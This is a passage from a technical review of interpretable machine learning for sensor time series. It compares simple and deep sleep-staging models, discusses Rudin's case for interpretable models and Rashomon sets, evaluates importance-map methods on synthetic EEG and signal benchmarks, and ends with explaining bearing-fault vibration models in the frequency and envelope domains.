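The network scored higher than the 2022 boosted trees on the Sleep-EDF SC recordings (0.81 versus 0.775), but lower on Sleep-EDF ST (0.77 versus 0.795) and MASS (0.80 versus 0.817).

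These pairs of numbers don't show which approach is better. AnySleep's ST result comes from eight nights and the 2022 result from 44. AnySleep had no MASS recordings in its training data, while the boosted trees were trained on recordings of other people in the same archive, which made their task easier. But AnySleep could use up to 23 channels there, and the boosted trees had four.

Differences in set-up can matter more than differences between models. On MESA, AnySleep scored 0.80 after training on 1,904 MESA nights and the other datasets. BIOT scored 0.724 after training on 270 people. Mehdi and colleagues cite another network that scored 0.57 on MESA after training on other data. The range of these scores is several times wider than any gap between simple and deep models in the 2022 study.

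Chung, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer-Based Sleep Stage Classification Enhanced by Clinical Information*, used another dataset, the Sleep Heart Health Study. Their transformer reached a macro F1 of 0.775 from the signals alone. When they also gave it events that experts had marked in each epoch, such as pauses in breathing, the score rose to 0.802. Adding age, sex and body mass index brought it to 0.803. Features that people can name can evidently still help a deep network trained on more than 6,000 recordings. But experts normally mark breathing events only while a person is asleep, so the marks partly reveal whether the person is asleep, and a fully automatic system would not have them.

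None of these newer studies trains a feature-based model and a current network on the same people and channels. The 2022 comparison is therefore still the closest to a fair test, but it does not show how today's pretrained networks would compare with hand-computed features given equal data.

### Rudin's argument

The sleep results fit Rudin's (2018) argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable, though she does not claim that simple models always match complex ones. She adds that researchers who assume a trade-off often never try to build an interpretable model.

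Rudin starts with data that already come as meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests, and argues that simple classifiers often perform about as well on them as complex ones. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if–then rules based on age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Rudin points out, COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. She also cites more relevant studies, in which interpretable methods predicted arrests about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

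The next premise is that understanding a model helps people improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct errors in the data and build better features, which improved performance far more than changing the algorithm did. A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit, which is one of her objections to DARPA's chart. The chart seems to show several algorithms applied once to the same data.

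Rudin accepts that images are different, because deep learning has brought large gains there and individual pixels mean little. For images, she proposes building interpretability into the network, for example by making it compare parts of a new image with stored examples. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

She concludes that developers should try interpretable models before settling for a black box in high-stakes decisions. She admits that this takes expertise and sometimes a lot of computation, but considers a flawed decision worse.

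The 2022 sleep study only partly supports Rudin's case by her own standards. She counts boosted trees among the complex classifiers, so their scores do not help her case. The logistic regression's scores do, but that model has 1,048 features, and she suggests that people can handle only about seven things at once.

### Why accurate simple models might exist

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. Many different models may fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

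Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, develop this idea mathematically. They call the collection of nearly equal models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models under consideration, $\hat L(f)$ the average error of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest error. For a tolerance $\theta$, the Rashomon set is

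$$\hat R(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \,\}.$$

Suppose four models classify 1,000 epochs as deep sleep or not, and the tolerance is 0.03, or 30 errors. In the first column of numbers below, all the labels are right. In the second, the scorer mislabelled 15% of the epochs at random, so some correct predictions count as errors and a few wrong ones count as correct.

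| Model | Errors, perfect labels | Errors, 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 20 | 164 |
| Logistic regression | 40 | 178 |
| Decision tree with three questions | 60 | 192 |
| One threshold on slow-wave power | 120 | 234 |
| Most errors allowed in the Rashomon set | 50 | 194 |

With perfect labels, the set includes only the boosted trees and the logistic regression. Noisy labels add the three-question tree, raising the *Rashomon ratio* (the size of the set divided by the size of the collection) from 2/4 to 3/4.

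Random mislabelling shrinks the measured differences between models, so more of them fall within the tolerance. This matters for sleep staging, where human scorers agree with each other on only about 83% of epochs. But the argument has a weakness, because noise makes the difference harder to see without making the simple model any better. In the example, the three-question tree still makes three times as many real mistakes as the boosted trees.

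In practice, collections of models are usually far too large to list, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier check. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Results on SC-20 fit this pattern, with logistic regression, boosted trees and the best networks trained on the same data all scoring between 0.80 and 0.81. On MASS the scores were further apart.

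They also examined 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth for classification and increasingly complex polynomials for regression. In every case, extra complexity reduced the error at first. Beyond a certain point, the error hardly changed while the Rashomon ratio fell. That point was often a good place to stop adding complexity. These results support the idea that models are often more complex than they need to be, but they don't guarantee that a readable model will be accurate enough. Their proofs that simpler models exist depend on whether the simpler class can closely approximate the larger one.

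### Where good features come from

Whether a simple model can do that for sensor data depends heavily on its inputs. A three-question tree given raw EEG readings could check only whether the voltage at particular moments exceeded some value, which is almost useless for identifying sleep stages. The tree becomes useful when its inputs include the share of slow waves, computed from those readings.

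Sleep researchers have had decades to work out which features to compute. Allan Rechtschaffen and Anthony Kales published standard scoring rules in 1968, and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine later revised them. The rules define the stages by brain rhythms, eye movements and muscle tension. The frequency bands in the 2022 study reflect the same knowledge. The band from 12 to 16 Hz captures sleep spindles, short bursts of activity that help to identify N2. People assign the stage labels by looking for such patterns, which helps explain why features describing those patterns can predict the labels.

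Many sensors lack the established scoring rules that sleep staging has. No manual defines a seizure by skin conductance and movement at the wrist, and when Kuschel and colleagues used hand-computed features for that task, they lost accuracy. Rudin's first premise requires meaningful features, and finding them may be the hardest part of working with such a sensor.

Van Der Donckt and colleagues' work suggests that finding useful features need not be so hard. They took all of theirs from existing software libraries, including tsfresh, a general collection for any kind of time series. A developer with an unfamiliar sensor could compute such features in an afternoon, then compare a simple model that uses them with a deep network on data from the same people. Rudin also accepts the use of black-box models to find out what level of performance is possible. If the network does much better, the features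 are probably missing something, and the developer then has to find out what the network has learned from the signal.

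## Testing importance maps on signals where the right answer is known

The most common way to find out which sensor readings a network used is to draw an importance map. This doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, but it is hard to check whether the map is faithful on real recordings, because nobody knows which readings the network actually used. Several groups have therefore built artificial signals in which they chose where to put the evidence.

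### Four ways to score a reading

Let $F(x)$ be the network's score for one class, given the readings $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The simplest map uses the *gradient*, which is how fast the score changes when one reading rises slightly:

$$G_i=\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The other three methods compare the window with a *baseline* $x'$, an input meant to contain no evidence, such as a row of zeros. *Occlusion* replaces one reading with its baseline value and records how far the score falls:

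$$O_i=F(x)-F(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ replaced by }x'_i).$$

*Integrated gradients* moves the whole window in small steps from the baseline to its real values. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance the reading has moved:

$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method starts from the baseline, puts the real readings in one at a time and notes how much each changes the score. The change depends on which readings are already in place, so the method averages over every possible order $\pi$:

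$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(x_{B(\pi,i)\cup\{i\}}\big)-F\big(x_{B(\pi,i)}\big)\Big].$$

Here $B(\pi,i)$ is the set of readings that go in before reading $i$, and $x_S$ has real values for the readings in $S$ and baseline values for the rest. A wristband window with 3,840 readings has far too many orders to try them all, so software samples some at random.

A model that takes two readings and computes the score $F=x_1x_2$ gives 6 at the input (2, 3). The gradient there is 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. With a baseline of (0, 0), removing either reading reduces the score to 0, so occlusion gives each reading 6. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the readings can be added. The first reading added contributes 0 and the second contributes 6, so each gets 3. Integrated gradients multiplies each reading's change from the baseline by its average gradient along the path,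 which also gives 3 for each ($2 \times 1.5$ for $x_1$ and $3 \times 1$ for $x_2$).

Changing the baseline to (1, 1) makes the baseline score 1. Putting $x_1$ in first adds 1, and $x_2$ then adds 4. In the other order, $x_2$ adds 2 and $x_1$ then adds 3. Averaged over the two orders, the Shapley values become 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$.

| Method | Scores with baseline (0, 0) | Scores with baseline (1, 1) |
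|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Occlusion | 6, 6 | 3, 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Shapley values | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |

The methods give different answers about which reading matters more, even though the model is fully known and none of them is wrong. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to the current input, while the others measure the effect of replacing the input with something else. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the difference from the baseline exactly between the readings (6 in the first column and 5 in the second), whereas occlusion includes the joint effect in both readings' scores and so counts it twice.

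### What does "nothing there" mean?

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for sensor data. Suppose a stress detector's score is 0.1 times heart rate plus skin conductance, and its wearer has a pulse of 72 and a conductance of 8 microsiemens. For a weighted sum like this, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give each input its weight times its difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, heart rate gets 7.2 and conductance gets 8, so the two seem about equally important. If the baseline is instead the wearer's resting state, with a pulse of 70 and a conductance of 2, heart rate gets 0.2 and conductance gets 6. The second map is much more useful because only the wearer's skin conductance is far from its resting level.

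Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that image researchers often use black pixels to stand for a missing feature, but that time series have no well-defined equivalent. A heart rate of zero, for example, still carries information, because it means that the heart has stopped or the band has come loose.

Many developers subtract each channel's average before training, so that zero means "average". This would fix the stress example, but integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a reading that is exactly average always scores zero. If a network rules out exertion because the pulse is a normal 70, the pulse will still score zero on the map.

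*Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (2022) describes methods that take replacement values from other recordings. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) replaces a reading using values from neighbouring moments in the same channel. This keeps the altered signal realistic, but in a slowly changing channel such as skin temperature, the neighbouring values are almost identical to the original, so replacing a single reading barely changes the signal.

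### Blocks of signal hidden in noise

The best-known controlled test is *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues. They generated tables of random noise with 50 channels and 50 moments, then added 1 to every number in a chosen block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block stayed in the middle in some datasets and moved in others. Some blocks covered more than 35% of the table, while others spanned only a few channels or a few moments and covered less than 5%. With seven kinds of noise, this made 70 datasets. The researchers trained four types of network and drew maps with ten methods, including the four above.

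The maps often marked the right moments but not the right channels. When a moment mattered, nearly all 50 channels received high scores, whether or not they contained any signal. For a wristband, such a map would show a doctor that second 14 mattered, but not whether movement or sweat was the reason. The ten methods differed little and often did no better than a random ranking. The type of network affected the results more than the method did.

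The same methods worked much better when the researchers treated the table as an image and gave it to an ordinary image network. They warn against this as a general solution, because models that treat time series as images often perform worse. Changing the network to improve the map can therefore reduce accuracy, which post-hoc methods are supposed to avoid.

Their remedy, *temporal saliency rescaling*, leaves the network unchanged and separates the importance of a moment from the importance of a channel, which the maps mix together. To get a moment's time score, the method sets all the channels at that moment to zero, redraws the map and adds up how much the scores change. For each moment whose time score passes a threshold, it repeats this with one channel at a time to get channel scores. The final importance of a reading is its time score multiplied by its channel score.

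On a network that slides its filters along time, rescaling raised the plain gradient map's combined precision and recall score from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the block moved. A perfect map would score 1, so these maps still contained many errors. Rescaling is also slow, since a wristband window with 960 time steps and four channels could need up to 4,800 extra maps. Because the method replaces readings with zeros, it suits artificial noise centred on zero better than it suits a pulse.

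Any test of this kind is also limited because the researchers know where they put the signal, but not which parts of it the network used. If a block contains 900 informative numbers, a network might classify perfectly using only 50 of them. A faithful map would then leave out most of the block and receive a lower score.

### When the classes differ in rhythm

*Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) tested importance maps on classes that differ in a property of the whole signal, such as its main frequency, rather than in a block at a particular location. The extended version, *What about the Latent Space?*, describes ten experiments on signals built from sine waves. In four, one class contained a distinctive shape that filled a fifth of the recording. In the other six, the classes differed in frequency, maximum height or phase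 (how far the wave was shifted in time).

The networks classified signals accurately by most of these properties. An ordinary convolutional network reached 96.1% accuracy on frequency, 96.3% on phase and 99.8% on height. But maps from integrated gradients, Shapley values and two other methods were not interpretable when the class depended on one of these properties.

The formula for integrated gradients helps to explain this. If a signal swings around a baseline of zero, every reading of zero gets a score of zero and the largest scores tend to fall on the peaks, so the map looks much like the signal. A developer who sees highlighted peaks might conclude that the network measures their height when it measures the time between them. Scoring frequencies instead of moments can avoid this mistake, and researchers have tried this with vibration data.

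When maps make no sense, the extended study recommends counterfactual examples, which show a similar signal from the other class. In its experiments, placing the two signals side by side made differences in height and phase visible, but the viewer still has to work out which of these differences the network used.

### Simulated brain waves

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, used more realistic signals. They placed artificial sources inside a computer model of the head, calculated the resulting voltages at 62 scalp electrodes and added noise. A convolutional network then classified one-second windows of these signals. In a timing task, it distinguished brief deflections that differed in timing, direction or source. In a frequency task, it identified which of four frequency bands a burst of waves fell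 into. In a location task, it identified whether the source was in the left or right half of the brain.

The researchers tested twelve methods in two ways. First, they measured the share of each map's total importance that fell within the simulated event, in both time and frequency. Second, they gave the network random weights or randomized the labels, then drew the maps again. A map that looks the same after this can't reveal much about what the network learned.

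Plain gradients often highlighted the right region, but they failed the second check because their maps hardly changed when the weights or labels were random. Plain gradients were the most common method in the researchers' survey of 33 EEG studies that had explained a network.

*DeepLIFT* did best overall. It compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the readings. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method, was close behind, and so was multiplying each gradient by its reading. *Grad-CAM*, which is popular for photographs, was accurate about electrodes but poor on timing. It takes its scores from the last convolutional layer, where pooling has blurred the timing, and stretches them to the length of the signal.

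These results look more encouraging than those from 2020, when DeepLIFT did no better than the other methods, but the EEG test was more lenient in one respect. A source in the brain affects every electrode to some extent, so the timing test counted all the electrodes during the event as correct. A map could therefore score well by marking every channel at the right moment, which was the typical error in the 2020 study.

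The frequency task was easier still. Each burst lasted 400 to 600 milliseconds in a one-second window, so a map with equal scores at every moment would place about half its importance on the burst. Even a perfect result would show only that the map highlighted the burst, not that the burst's frequency was what mattered. The researchers acknowledge that a map by itself rarely identifies the feature behind a prediction.

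As the researchers increased the noise, the network's accuracy on the frequency task fell from 98.0% to 42.0%, and Grad-CAM's electrode maps deteriorated faster than those of the other methods. The choice of mapping method may therefore depend on how noisy the recordings are.

### Deletion tests

For real recordings, most researchers use a *deletion test*, in which they remove the readings with the highest scores and measure how much the model's accuracy drops. Kuschel and colleagues do much the same with their features.

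Deleting readings is difficult because a signal cannot have gaps, so the researchers have to fill them with other values. For example, the small filter with weights −1, 0 and +1, which responds to steep rises, outputs 0 on a steady pulse of 70. If a deletion test sets one reading to zero, the signal jumps from 0 back to 70 at the end of the gap, and the filter outputs 70 there. A natural rise of two beats would give only 2. The training data probably contained no such jumps, so the network's prediction may change because of the jump rather than the missing information. A bad map could pass the test just because its deletions are widely scattered and create many jumps.

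Ismail and colleagues could avoid this by replacing deleted values with fresh noise of the same kind, but only because they had generated the data themselves. Even then, a steep fall in accuracy was a poor guide to a map's quality, since in most cases the maps that caused the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall. *Perturbation Effect*, by Simic, Sabol and Veas, also provides evidence that the most common deletion measure is misleading for time series.

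Another proposal is to retrain the model on the damaged data so that it adapts to the gaps. But the retrained model may rely on different evidence from the original, which is the model being explained.

### Effects that cancel out

In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) found a separate flaw in deletion tests. A reading can support a prediction or count against it, but many methods report only the size of the effect. If a test deletes several readings at once, their opposite effects can cancel out.

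A model might give a patient a 0.60 probability of dying, with reading A raising the probability by 0.30, reading B lowering it by 0.30, and readings C and D each raising it by 0.05. A good map ranks A and B highest, but deleting both leaves the probability at 0.60. A poor map ranks C and D highest, and deleting those changes the probability to 0.50, so the poor map scores better on the deletion test.

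To prevent this, Jang and colleagues delete the readings one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and add up the changes regardless of their direction:

$$\text{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\big\rVert_1.$$

CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference. In the formula, $x_k$ is the window after $k$ deletions, $F$ gives the probabilities of all the classes, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. In the example, the good map scores 1.2 and the poor one 0.2, because each change is counted for both "dies" and "survives".

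They compared the two measures on a network that predicts in-hospital deaths from MIMIC-III patient records. The recent methods Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ report only the size of an effect.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after deleting the top 10% (lower is better) | CPD after 50 deletions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked with signs | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
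| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

Integrated gradients looks mediocre or excellent depending on the measure and on whether the ranking keeps the signs. Researchers who relied on the older test could easily have tried to improve methods in the wrong direction.

TIMING is a modified form of integrated gradients. The original method shrinks the whole signal towards zero, so a pulse that climbs from 70 to 90 becomes one that climbs from 35 to 45. This preserves the shape but makes the values unrealistic. TIMING keeps randomly chosen stretches at their real values and shrinks only the rest, so the inputs stay closer to real ones and the method can also measure the effect of breaking up a pattern. It uses a different random selection at each step of the shrinking, so it needs about as much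 computation as the original.

However, TIMING's CPD is only 0.024 higher than that of ordinary integrated gradients, and each figure has an uncertainty of 0.021. Integrated gradients already had most of TIMING's lead over the newer methods. CPD also still depends on damaged inputs, and a ranking that makes the prediction jump up and down can score highly. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating supporting and opposing readings would inflate the score.

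Other work addresses delayed effects and outdated test models. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) measures a reading's effect at several later times, which is useful when, for example, a fall in blood pressure changes the predicted risk an hour later. *WinTSR* (2024) extends temporal saliency rescaling and criticizes earlier studies for testing mostly simple networks. Its software covers more than 20 recent models, including three foundation models.

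### Maps of real sleep recordings

Sleep staging offers a partial substitute for a known answer, because the scoring rules associate each stage with certain brain waves. In *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026) tested whether importance maps follow those waves. For each 30-second window, they measured how the strength of the relevant frequency band varied over time, using slow waves for N3 and sleep spindles for N2. They then calculated the rank correlation between that curve and the map, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

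Integrated gradients ranked first among five methods on the Sleep-EDF recordings, with average correlations from 0.09 for wakefulness to 0.29 for N3. Grad-CAM's were all below 0.03. The ranking supports the researchers' conclusion that integrated gradients matches the physiology best, but even a correlation of 0.29 is weak.

A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because the scoring rules describe what human experts look for and the network may have learned something else. The map could be wrong, or it could correctly describe a network that doesn't use those rules.

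A high correlation can mislead too. Integrated gradients multiplies by the reading, so its scores tend to be larger where the waves are larger, and the comparison curve also measures the size of the waves. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may account for some of the agreement. Their results on DREAMT, a collection of recordings from 100 adults at a sleep clinic, add to the suspicion. Among the people without sleep apnoea, the network recognised N3 poorly, with an F1 of only 0.33, yet the N3 maps for this group had the highest correlation in the study, 0.31. A map showing only the size of the signal would be a useful control, and the researchers plan to add such trivial comparisons.

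*EXCODER* (2026) points to an approach in which the importance map scores codes rather than the signal itself. A network first compresses the signal into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list, which removes some of the noise and leaves fewer items to score. Readers can't interpret a code, though, until somebody works out what it stands for.

### Attention weights

Transformers already calculate *attention weights* to mix the contents of different moments. Displayed as an importance map, these weights seem to offer an explanation without extra computation.

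But a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the prediction, because later layers may discard what they receive. Suppose a network gives moment A a weight of 0.9 and moment B a weight of 0.1. If the final layer multiplies A's content by 0 and B's by 5, A contributes nothing to the prediction and B contributes 0.5 times its content. The weights are also the same whichever class the user asks about, so they can't show whether a moment supports "seizure" or "no seizure".

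Some forms of attention have done better in tests. *What about the Latent Space?* reports consistently reliable explanations from an LSTM with *input-cell attention*, which lets the network draw on inputs from several moments at once. The design did not consistently reduce accuracy. It was more accurate than an ordinary LSTM on shapes (93.1% versus 85.4%) and on phase (95.1%, where the ordinary LSTM was close to guessing), but less accurate on frequency (93.8% versus 97.5%).

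Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HealthCAT*, combine attention with gradients. Their transformer predicts a person's health status from a wristband. One dataset covers a week in the lives of 206 teenagers in the Pacific Islands, with one row per hour, and the task is to predict whether their weight is healthy. The other consists of the DREAMT recordings, with the task of detecting sleep apnoea. For class $c$, the score of moment $t$ is

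$$s_t^c=\sum_{l}\alpha_t^{l}\sum_{d}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{t,d}^{l}}\,h_{t,d}^{l}.$$

The $h$ values represent the moment in layer $l$, $y^c$ is the network's output for the class, and $\alpha$ is the attention weight. The inner sum multiplies gradients by these values, much as the better EEG methods do, but inside the network. The score can therefore be positive or negative and depends on the class, which corrects one of the main faults of raw attention.

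HealthCAT also predicted better than the models it was compared with. On the teenagers' data, its F1 score was 0.822, compared with 0.759 for an ordinary transformer. The explanations didn't cause this gain, because the software calculates them after the network has been trained. Yu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the network's design and the way they prepared the data.

They did test faithfulness, but only against chance. They set the lowest-scoring hours to zero and compared the resulting F1 with what happened when they chose the hours at random. These are the results for the teenagers:

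| Share of hours set to zero | F1, lowest-scoring hours removed | F1, random hours removed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.728 | 0.695 |
| 50% | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| 75% | 0.758 | 0.635 |

The scores contain some information, since removing random hours always hurt performance more than removing low-scoring ones. But removing the lowest-scoring quarter of the hours still lowered F1 from 0.822 to 0.728, about three quarters of the fall that random removal caused. If those hours were unimportant, F1 should have changed little. Oddly, the model also did better with 75% of the hours missing than with 25%.

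Yu and colleagues suggest that heavy removal filters out noise. Two other explanations also fit the figures. The zeros may confuse the network, as in any deletion test. The ranking may also have used signed scores, in which case the "lowest" hours include important ones with the strongest evidence against the predicted class. The paper does not compare HealthCAT's scores with integrated gradients or any other type of map, recompute them with random weights, or test them on artificial data with a known answer.

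The healthy and apnoea labels in Yu and colleagues' results may also be swapped. The paper describes 74% of the DREAMT participants as healthy. Sandhu and colleagues, using the same 100 people and the same threshold, count 49 with mild or moderate apnoea, excluding severe cases, so at most 51 can be healthy. A swap would leave the F1 much the same, but every explanation would then support the opposite diagnosis.

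HealthCAT presents its scores as charts of the day. For one teenager in the healthy category, 40 to 50 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity at nine in the morning counted strongly in favour of that prediction. The removal test assessed whole rankings across many people, so it provides no evidence that the score for any particular hour is right. This matters because a health researcher could easily read the chart as advice about when to exercise.

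## Bearing faults: checking a vibration model against physics

Engineers can calculate how a damaged bearing changes a vibration signal, so they can check a model's explanation against that calculation. HealthCAT's charts have no such reference, because nobody knows which hours of a teenager's week should predict a healthy weight.

A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn inside a fixed housing. The inner ring turns with the shaft, the outer ring stays still, and steel balls roll between them. If the outer ring has a crack, each ball that rolls over it causes a small impact, which a vibration sensor on the housing can record.

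### How often the balls hit a crack

The balls circle the shaft at a little under half its speed, because one of the two surfaces they roll on is standing still. If the shaft turns $f_r$ times a second, each ball completes

$$\frac{f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

circuits a second. Here $d$ is the diameter of a ball, $D$ is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and $\alpha$ is the angle at which the balls press against the rings. Each of the $n$ balls hits the crack once per circuit, so the impact rate is

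$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{n}{2}\,f_r\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right).$$

Many researchers test their models on recordings from Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*. The university's engineers cut small faults into bearings with electric sparks, put them back into a motor and recorded the vibration under different loads. One of these bearings has 9 balls with a diameter of 7.94 mm, a circle of 39.04 mm and a contact angle of zero. At 1,797 revolutions a minute, the shaft turns 29.95 times a second, which gives

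$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{9}{2}\times 29.95\times\left(1-\frac{7.94}{39.04}\right)\approx 107\text{ Hz}.$$

The 107 Hz rate is about 3.6 times the shaft frequency. An unbalanced shaft mostly vibrates at its own frequency and whole multiples of it, so a pattern that repeats at 107 Hz points to the bearing. For a crack in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the rate rises to 162 Hz.

The rhythm is hard to see among the signal's own frequencies, though. Each impact makes the metal ring like a bell, at a much higher frequency of perhaps 3,000 Hz. In simplified form, the signal is a ringing that swells and fades 107 times a second:

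$$\big(1+\cos(2\pi\cdot 107t)\big)\cos(2\pi\cdot 3000t).$$

Multiplying this out gives three waves, at 2,893, 3,000 and 3,107 Hz, and none at 107 Hz. Engineers therefore trace the *envelope*, which is the outline of the signal's peaks. Here the envelope is $1+\cos(2\pi\cdot 107t)$, which oscillates only at the impact rate. To diagnose a fault, engineers look for peaks in the envelope's spectrum at the fault frequency and its harmonics (whole-number multiples).

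### Moving a map from time to frequency

When a network takes raw vibration as input, each reading gets an importance score. At 12,000 readings a second, a 107 Hz fault strikes once every 112 readings, and few people could spot that rhythm in a map of the scores over time. Training a new network on frequencies would produce a more readable map, but it would explain the new network instead of the original.

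Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, avoid retraining. They use the Fourier transform $T$, which rewrites a window as a sum of waves with fixed frequencies. Its inverse turns those waves back into the original readings. The researchers put both steps in front of the finished network $f$:

$$f(x)=f\big(T^{-1}(T(x))\big).$$

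The steps cancel out, so the predictions stay the same. Between the steps, the window is a list of frequencies, which a mapping method can score instead of the readings.

With layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that the researchers mainly use, the new scores follow directly from the old ones. If $c_{k,n}$ is the amount that the wave with frequency $k$ adds to reading $x_n$, and $R_n$ is that reading's importance, the frequency's importance is

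$$R_k=\sum_n\frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n}R_n.$$

Suppose a reading of 5 consists of 4 from a slow wave and 1 from a fast one, and the reading's importance is 10. The slow wave gets 8 of the 10 and the fast wave gets 2. Each frequency's score is the sum of its shares over all the readings. For integrated gradients, the software treats the inverse transform as the network's first layer and calculates the map as usual.

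The researchers tested this on artificial signals in which a network had to detect up to four particular frequencies. The time maps spread importance over the whole signal. In the frequency maps, 94% of the positive importance fell on the right frequencies, or 80% when the signals were noisier.

*Filter-bank* methods score bands of frequencies rather than single ones. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, split a window into $L$ bands and multiply each by a number $m_l$ between 0 and 1, so that 0 removes the band and 1 keeps it. The software then adjusts these numbers to minimize

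$$D+\lambda\max\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}m_l-r,\;0\Big),$$

where $D$ measures how badly the prediction from the remaining bands matches the original one. The second term penalizes keeping more than a small share $r$ of the bands, typically 5% to 15%. The result is a small set of bands that is enough to preserve the prediction.

To test the maps, Brüsch and colleagues kept only the top-scoring 10% of frequencies. On recordings of spoken digits, the network gave the correct digit an average probability of 0.91 when FLEXtime chose the frequencies and 0.60 when integrated gradients did. On sleep EEG the two methods were close, at 0.75 and 0.71, while a random choice gave 0.29.

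Neither team tested its method on vibration data. In the bearing example above, both methods would highlight frequencies around 3,000 Hz, where the metal rings, but an engineer would still not know whether the network had detected the 107 Hz rhythm.

### Do accurate networks use the fault frequency?

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, therefore moved the map to the envelope spectrum. An envelope by itself is not enough to rebuild the signal, because it leaves out the fast ringing. The researchers store the ringing's phase $r$ separately and hold it fixed. If $z$ is the envelope spectrum, the original signal is

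$$x=T^{-1}(z)\cos(r).$$

In the example, $z$ contains the 107 Hz rhythm and $r$ contains the 3,000 Hz ringing. The network receives the rebuilt signal, and the mapping method scores the parts of $z$.

Decker and colleagues used recordings made by Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues at Paderborn University. These cover six healthy bearings, six with artificially damaged outer rings, and five with genuine damage from accelerated wear tests. Decker and colleagues trained three networks to tell healthy bearings from artificially damaged ones at 1,500 revolutions a minute. They then tested the networks on genuine damage, both at that speed and at 900 revolutions a minute. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that imitates an engineer by reporting a fault if enough of the envelope's energy lies at the fault frequency and its harmonics.

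In the table, the first number in each cell is precision, the share of reported faults that were real. The second is recall, the share of real faults that the model found.

| Model | Artificial damage (training data) | Genuine damage | Genuine damage, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.956 | 0.994 / 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.814 | 0.996 / 0.524 |
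| Fully connected network | 0.980 / 0.996 | 0.958 / 0.639 | 0.487 / 0.462 |
| Engineer's rule | 0.949 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.751 | 0.657 / 0.844 |

The networks perform almost equally well on the training data but differ widely on genuine damage. At the new speed, even the best network missed about four faults in ten. The rule's F1 there is about 0.74, slightly above the convolutional network's 0.73. But the researchers used each dataset's labels to set the rule's threshold for that dataset, an advantage the networks lacked.

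The researchers tested whether a network relied on the frequencies an engineer would check by calculating the share of its importance map that fell on the fault frequency and ten harmonics. They allowed a margin of 2% because real bearings deviate slightly from the formula. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, these frequencies cover about 200 of the spectrum's 32,000 Hz, so an even map would place less than 1% of its importance there. A second measure squares the scores first, which gives more weight to tall peaks. If the fault frequency scores 6 and 14 other frequencies score 1 each, squaring raises the fault frequency's share from 30% to 72%.

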